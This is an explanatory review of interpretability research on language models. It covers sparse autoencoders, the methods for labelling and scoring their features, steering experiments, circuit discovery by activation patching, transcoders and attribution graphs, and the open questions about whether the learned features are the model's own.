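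Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version. According to McDougall and colleagues, each layer has SAEs at three places: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The SAEs at each place come in two dictionary sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and two levels of sparsity, which makes 12 SAEs per layer. Four layers of each model have more options, with up to a million latents on the residual stream.

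For the chat models, the team started from the SAEs for the base models and continued training them on conversations made up of real users' prompts and Gemma's replies. Templeton and colleagues had listed the lack of such data as a limitation of their work. The collection also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and dictionaries that cover several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues intend these for studying how a model carries out multi-step computations.

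By then, Google DeepMind had become less interested in improving the method itself. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the company's interpretability team had lowered the priority of basic research on tools like SAEs, but hoped the collection would still be useful to others. In the technical report, McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to investigate strange behaviour in models. One open problem they suggest is finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

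## How is the meaning of a learned feature worked out and tested?

Training gives each latent a number and two directions but doesn't identify what the latent represents. To find out, researchers usually start with the passages that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common. The strongest examples can hide polysemanticity, so careful researchers also read passages from the rest of the latent's activation range. They can also multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's later weights, which gives a rough list of the tokens the latent makes more likely.

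The result is a short label, such as "Arabic script". A label can imply several claims, which need different tests:

- **Specificity:** when the latent is active, the property in the label is present.
- **Sensitivity:** when the property is present, the latent is active.
- **Causal effect:** changing the latent changes the model's output in a way that fits the label.
- **Universality:** a similar latent appears in other models.

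### An Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues tested all four claims on one latent in their one-layer transformer. They needed a way to recognise Arabic script that didn't depend on the latent, so they built a detector that scores a piece of text $s$ by

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}.$$

A positive score means that $s$ is more common in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

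Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. By Bayes' rule, the latent is over 3,000 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other token. The share of Arabic tokens is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. This is strong evidence that the latent is specific to Arabic script, at least at high activations.

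These percentages are not evidence of sensitivity, because they could be the same if the latent missed most Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the latent's activity and the detector's score. Both false alarms and misses would lower this correlation, which was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. The latent often misses the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another latent is active instead. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character in two, the latent typically responds only to the second half. The label "Arabic script" is therefore slightly too broad.

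A low correlation can also come from a flaw in the detector. The correlation for a latent that responds to base64 text was only 0.38, mostly because the detector also picked up hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent.

To test the Arabic latent's causal effect, the team set it to zero while the model read real text. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the only predictions that improved were for punctuation that other scripts also use. The team then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model, which would normally continue counting, produced Arabic script. Setting the latent to zero is better evidence that the model uses it in ordinary text, while forcing it on shows what it can do where it would normally be inactive.

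In the test of universality, the best match in the dictionary from a second transformer had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent and also responded to Arabic script.

They chose this latent partly because a program can easily recognise Arabic characters. Most properties, such as being about fantasy games, have no such simple detector, and nobody can check millions of latents by hand.

### Labels written by language models

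*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that Cunningham and colleagues later applied to SAEs. A language model writes a label for a unit, and a model then predicts the unit's activity from the label alone. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is now usually called the simulation score. More than 1,000 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring label only describes a correlation, so it might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

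Simulation is expensive because the model must make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed several cheaper scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For *detection*, a language model reads whole passages and uses the label to decide which ones activate the latent. For *fuzzing*, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $600 for detection and $700 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

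The two scores can disagree in useful ways. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the", but only in mathematical text, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label can do well on fuzzing because it matches the right tokens. It should do much worse on detection, because most English passages contain "the", whether or not they are mathematical.

Paulo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the examples given to the labelling model. Labels based only on the strongest activations were good at excluding passages where the latent was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of the weaker ones but were sometimes too vague. Researchers who also use only the strongest activations for scoring will not notice this difference.

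### How convincing examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that the examples that most activate a neuron can badly mislead. The paper studied BERT, an older language model from Google. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described events and began with a date. In novels, the top examples described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets.

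Annotators also read the top ten sentences for random directions, without knowing whether each list held top examples or randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, but in 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. An SAE latent is inactive on most text, which may make it less prone to this illusion. But a clear pattern in ten examples from one dataset is still weak evidence for a label.

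A label can fit a latent's strong activations well and its weak ones less well. Templeton and colleagues found this for four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by having another Claude model rate how well about 1,000 activating examples of each latent fitted its label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activity may represent a related idea or a less confident guess, in which case the label is too narrow. It could also come from interference from other features, or from slightly wrong feature directions, as Bricken and colleagues suspected. Templeton and colleagues were not too worried, because the strongest activations affect the output most.

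A learned unit can have perfect scores and still lack sensitivity. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) examined a unit for words such as "search" and "looking" that had perfect detection and fuzzing scores but was inactive on several such words in the same passages. The scores did not reflect this, partly because the inactive examples were random passages, few of which are about searching. An earlier test of the GPT-4 labels, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), checked whether neurons were active on all the text that referred to the labelled concept and on no other text. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

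### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. A latent for errors in code gave more precise results. It was active on misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Fixing it at three times its maximum made the model output a false error message for correct code, and fixing it at a large negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the fault.

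Templeton and colleagues consider this compelling evidence because they had based the labels only on the text that activates the latents. They also steered the model in contexts where the latents were inactive, so the effects were not just a continuation of the topic. This is a good argument that the directions are connected to the concepts in their labels, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses them in the same way. Ten times the highest normal value is far outside the range that later layers usually receive, and values that large could have effects that ordinary activations don't.

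Steering also shows what a latent promotes, which can differ from what activates it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B for which they had reliable descriptions of both. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of the latents, and different but related concepts for 63.7%. One of the related cases was a latent that was active on text about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For the other 7.0%, the descriptions had no clear connection. One such latent was active on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". The boundary between "same" and "related" is loose, and some related pairs are very close, such as legal citations and "statutes". Still, a single label often leaves out part of what a latent does.

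Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made a Gemma model write words associated with reputation, but they could not find a simple description of what activated it. They therefore proposed *intervention scoring*, which measures how much better a language model predicts a latent's label from steered text than from ordinary text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that seem meaningless from their inputs may have a clear effect on the output.

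### Coffee and coffins

In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They reproduced the basic results. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

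A latent in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", actually responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". This result fitted the latent's activity but showed that the label was wrong. A test that used only prompts about coffee might well have seemed to confirm the label, because suppressing "coff" should also suppress "coffee". A steering experiment can distinguish between two labels only if they predict different results for the chosen prompt.

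Other labels failed in different ways. One latent, supposedly for wine and coffee, was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Another, labelled as references to climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different parts of the same text and had different effects when steered.

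The strength of steering mattered too:

| Label of the latent | Start of the sentence | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | margarita | coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

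At strength 8, the coffee latent also began to damage the model's grammar. These results show that a label is not a reliable guide to what steering will do, but they don't show how often labels fail, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and used a fixed random seed. The answer may have changed from baseball to soccer only because soccer was already likely and a small change was enough to put it first. Researchers have separately used benchmarks to compare steering with latents to simpler methods.

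### Agents that test their own labels

Researchers can easily catch many of these mistakes by testing the latent on new text. A researcher who suspects that a latent responds to coffee can write a sentence about a coffin and check whether the latent responds to that too. Recent systems automate these tests.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built with GPT-5 that tests possible labels for a latent. The system starts with ten top-activating examples and four possible labels. It writes text that should activate the latent if a label is correct, runs the text through the model, and then accepts, rejects or revises the label. It can keep several labels for a polysemantic latent. In one case, Neuronpedia had labeled a latent "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and narrowed the label to "can't".

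Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's in three models, using ten latents from each of four layers. Generative accuracy measures how reliably new text written from a label activates the latent. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.12 and SAGE's scored 0.67. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, the scores were closer, at 0.12 and 0.23. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a label predicts activations on other text, improved much less, from 0.52–0.70 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.65–0.83 with SAGE's across all layers and models. This suggests that many older labels describe the existing examples adequately but not the rule behind them.

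Liu and colleagues built a similar agent, DAFI, that describes inputs and outputs separately. To score an input label, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the latent and some closely related ones that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first group that activates it and $B$ the share of the second group that doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}.$$

A very broad label might have $A = 0.9$ but $B = 0.3$, which gives a score of 0.45, compared with a simple average of 0.6. Related prompts are a much harder test than random passages. On 100 latents, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. However, DAFI has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the same kind of score to revise its labels.

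For outputs, a label scores higher for covering tokens that the latent promotes and lower for covering tokens that it suppresses. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well DAFI explains the connection between input and output. On a sample of 40 latents, two human researchers agreed with at least 92% of the model's decisions about whether an explanation was good enough.

### Can we trust the scores?

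Better labels are hard to recognise if the scores are unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring for the same latents while changing the text collection, the random choice of examples, the labelling model or the wording of the label. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but scores for individual latents did not. When only the choice of examples changed, lasting differences between latents accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores for one model and 7% for the other. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best-scoring latents on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict.

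Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed, although Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection). These findings are compatible because the human comparison covered only 81 labels and did not test whether the scores would stay the same in another run. Small differences between SAEs in any of these scores therefore mean little unless researchers scored both with the same procedure and repeated it.

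An interpretability agent tested against published findings may reproduce them from memory instead of rediscovering them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude could list the components of a well-known circuit, and what each one does, without running any experiments.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses 80 artificial features whose correct labels are known in advance. Each feature also has a false label that swaps which of two scenes activates the feature more strongly. Both labels correctly predict when the feature is active, so they score the same on a test that checks only whether it is active.

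## How do features combine into circuits?

To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to label its latents correctly and also find out what activates them and how their activity affects later layers. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. In *Zoom In*, the units were features and the connections were weights. Early research on language models mostly used larger units, such as whole attention heads, because researchers had no reliable way to find features in those models.

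### Activation patching

To find out which units belong to a circuit, researchers usually run a model on two similar prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", which a model should continue with "is" and "are". The method, called activation patching, has four steps:

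1. Run the model on "The teacher" and measure how strongly it prefers the plural verb, $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$.
2. Run it on "The teachers" and save the activation of one unit.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, but replace that unit's activation with the saved one and let the later layers respond.
4. Measure $m$ again. The change is the unit's effect.

Suppose $m$ is −2 for the first prompt and +2 for the second. If copying one neuron's activation raises $m$ from −2 to −1, that neuron alone can produce a quarter of the difference. Copying a unit's activation has no effect if it is the same on both prompts, even if the model could not write English without that unit. This helps isolate grammatical number, but it also means the choice of the second prompt limits what the experiment can find.

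Testing hundreds of thousands of latents this way would take a separate run for each. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from the gradient of $m$:

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all units together. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate except in the earliest layers, so they used a slower version that takes gradients at ten points between the two activations.

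### Induction heads

One of the first circuits that researchers found in transformers continues repeated sequences. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the circuit makes "Sally" more likely to come next. It needs two attention heads in different layers. At the position of "Sally", a previous-token head records that the preceding token was "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", an induction head uses that record to attend to "Sally" and raises its score.

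The circuit also works on random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it can't depend on memorised phrases. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in small models without MLP layers. Induction heads form quite suddenly during training, at about the same time as models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, calls this a phase change.

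### The name-completion circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks the name that should end a sentence. In one example, the text stops after "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Starting from the output, Wang and colleagues patched the paths between heads, using versions of each sentence with three unrelated names. The main steps of the circuit are:

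- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
- At the last word, S-inhibition heads (the S is for "subject") pick up this record and make the next heads pay less attention to "John".
- Name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes induction heads, but it uses their output to locate the repeated name rather than to predict the next word. A head's best-known role therefore does not reliably indicate what it does in a new circuit.

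The whole circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. They then replaced the output of the heads outside the circuit with averages. The difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit had a faithfulness of 87%. However, they left the MLP layers intact, and the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are removed.

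The circuit also led to a successful prediction. Since the model depends on detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that mentions Mary again should cause more errors. With such a sentence, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without an extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

But a faithful circuit is not necessarily complete. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the score difference dropped by just 5%, because other heads compensated. They added these backup heads to the circuit, then removed various sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model. A complete circuit should still match the model after each removal. A search for the worst cases found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score difference.

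The 87% also depends on how researchers run the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) removed connections instead of whole heads, which more closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. The median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average can look good even when individual scores are far too high or too low.

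Some of this disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because its weights were compiled from a short program rather than trained. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. Similarly, a circuit for completing names may or may not include the parts that determine that a name should come next. A faithfulness score means little unless researchers also state what the circuit is meant to explain.

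The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness score it must reach. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that a circuit for the same task needed 1,000 connections at 85% faithfulness, 4,000 at 90% and 16,000 at 95%. An adversarially trained version of the model needed only 2,000 for 95%.

### From heads to latents

Heads and neurons often have several unrelated functions, so even a faithful circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues instead built circuits from SAE latents. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70M. They then treated each latent and each SAE's reconstruction error as units to patch.

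On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these units explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison is biased towards the latents, because a single error unit can contain a whole vector of unexplained activity. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupts the model.

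They also examined one circuit in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular and promote matching verbs. Others detect the clause between the subject and its verb, and help carry the information about the subject's number past it. This version of the circuit had only 86 units, few enough to examine by hand, but its faithfulness was 0.21, so it left out most of the behaviour.

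The paper's best-known experiment removed a classifier's reliance on gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. Profession and gender therefore predicted the labels equally well. The team found the latents that most affected the classifier, had a person judge which ones were irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They tested the result on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

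| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the irrelevant latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession. The edited and retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the edit used no balanced data. Removing neurons instead gave only 75.5% accuracy on profession. This is good evidence that the latents separated gender from profession better than neurons did, but the case is a favourable one because a person can easily recognise latents for pronouns and women's names. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved the result further with SAEs specialised for a particular kind of text. Their latents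 accounted for part of what the original circuit had left as error.

### Transcoders

SAEs can show which latents are active before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer turned one set into the other. Every path through the layer involves its neurons, and because they are nonlinear, one latent's effect on another can change from prompt to prompt.

A transcoder learns to imitate the layer itself. It takes the MLP's input, activates a few latents, and uses them to predict the MLP's output. As in an SAE, each latent has an encoder direction $e$ and a decoder direction $d$. If we leave aside attention and rescaling, the connection from latent $s$ to a latent $t$ in a later layer is just

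$$w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t.$$

For example, if $d_s = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $e_t = (1,\ 0.5)$, the weight is 1, so $s$ with a strength of 3 adds 3 to the sum that determines whether $t$ is active.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Models often seem to strengthen the same concept over several layers. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version merged them into latents in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

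The shorter circuit, from the cross-layer transcoder, is easier to read but may be less accurate. The longer circuit contained latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other in turn. If the model really works that way, the shorter circuit leaves out part of the mechanism.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic used these transcoders to trace how an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to individual prompts. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active latents, errors and possible outputs. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

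1. **Replace the MLPs.** They substitute the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP layer. For the 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million latents, and its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.
2. **Add the errors.** For the prompt they want to explain, they add back the difference between each prediction and the true MLP output. The activations now match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the errors.
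3. **Freeze attention.** They take the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run and treat them as constants. The input to each latent is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes, each equal to the earlier node's activity times a connection weight.
4. **Prune the graph.** They keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers group similar latents by hand.

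The added errors guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed latents in the original model to test the graph's predictions. Across pairs of latents, the predicted influence of the earlier latent on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier one. Predictions of how a change would alter the model's activations were reasonably good one layer later but much worse after many layers. So the graphs seem more reliable for broad groups of latents and short paths than for long chains of individual latents.

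### From Dallas to Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it predicts "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found two paths in the attribution graph that contribute to this prediction. In one, the model first identifies the state. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name latents together activate latents that promote "Austin". The other path is a memorised link that runs more directly from Dallas to Austin.

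Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by suppressing one group of latents at a time. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of a different state. Some replacements that were not US states needed larger changes to have the same effect.

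Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. These latents also influenced the word "like", which helps lead up to "rabbit". The team had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

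Changing the latents at the line break could change the whole second line, but the same change at other tokens had no effect on the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating latents for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found such latents in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder may have missed some relevant latents.

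*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) estimates that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it presents the successes. These cases show that a mechanism can occur, but not how often it does. Other researchers can look for more cases with the library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which generates attribution graphs for several open models.

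### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention hides the steps that determine which tokens the model attends to. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about "Aunt Sally" and asked it to continue a second "Aunt", the graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. It didn't show that attention had found "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is what an induction head does. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

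Attempts in 2025 and 2026 to explain attention begin with the score that sets how strongly one position attends to another. Before normalisation, the score is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix for each head. If both vectors are sums of latents, the score becomes

$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i\, f_j\; d_i^\top \Omega\, d_j,$$

so researchers can attribute it to pairs of latents, one from each position. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 active latents at each position, a single score in a single head has 10,000 terms, and several heads may share the work.

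The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for well-known people suppress latents that make the model decline to answer. Researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin to find this. Errors can obstruct the analysis just as much. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

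### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but describing the whole model would require connections that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found many sensible connections of this kind by studying only latents active on two-digit addition. For example, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes latents for sums ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found that this latent also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

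Outside such a narrow domain, many of the strongest connections make no apparent sense. A possible explanation is superposition. If the latents' directions are only nearly perpendicular, even unrelated latents have non-zero weights between them. Connections that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say their team studied single prompts mainly to avoid them.

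In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) identified specific interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder for its MLP layer, then calculated the weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, including those that determine attention. This expanded the model to about 331 million weights.

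For example, the model reads "ACETYLCHOLINE" as several tokens. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes it worse. The harm is usually small because other parts of the model have more influence on the prediction.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness measures how much the model's loss rises without it. A weight's size predicted neither score well. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

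Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total loss of about 3.3 at the end of training, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model had. In a random sample, 48% of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that the best 2.4% could provide 90% of the total benefit, but even that would be about 8 million weights for a one-layer model.

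They think that better units would give a simpler description. That may be right, but we would expect the same result if this model's computation had no simple description in any units. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by training models whose weights are mostly zero.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A small circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

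Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation that fitted its activity. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

Intervention tests could not determine which of two XOR algorithms the network used. The team searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. An assignment of neurons to steps passed if changing those neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. The team found 159 assignments that passed, including some for each algorithm.

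As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are far simpler than language models, and most have many more neurons than their task requires. Some of the 85 circuits may also be parts of one redundant mechanism, like GPT-2's name-mover heads and their backups. A completeness test could rule out circuits that are missing parts of such a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests of this kind, but doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

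How much this matters depends on the goal. Someone who wants to remove a classifier's reliance on gender can use any circuit that predicts the effect of the edit. But under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation refer to things that exist, two incompatible accounts of the same network can't both be right, even if they pass every test researchers have tried.

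## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features?

A circuit made of latents describes the model only if the latents themselves do. They could reflect the SAE's size, its random starting weights, or patterns in the text that any network would pass along. If the latents do describe the model, an SAE with a different size or random start should find mostly the same ones, and an SAE trained on a model with scrambled weights should find much worse ones. An SAE should also find the right units in the rare cases where researchers already know them.

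### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting and suggested that the model has a set of true features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small SAE would then summarise each cluster with one latent, and the exact number of latents would matter little. But latents didn't always divide neatly as the SAEs grew, and some merged.

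Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent should also be active on "lion", but the specific one may prevent this.

Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "lion" is their sum. Two separate latents would need a total strength of 2 to rebuild it. A single latent pointing along the sum needs only $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), so the penalty is smaller, whether it applies to total strength or to the number of active latents. The "starts with L" latent is then inactive on "lion". It may still be active only on words that start with L, in which case a test of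 specificity would miss the problem.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is novel, meaning it contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The new latent can then replace the similar ones in the smaller SAE. Trying every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 the paper classes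 a latent as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

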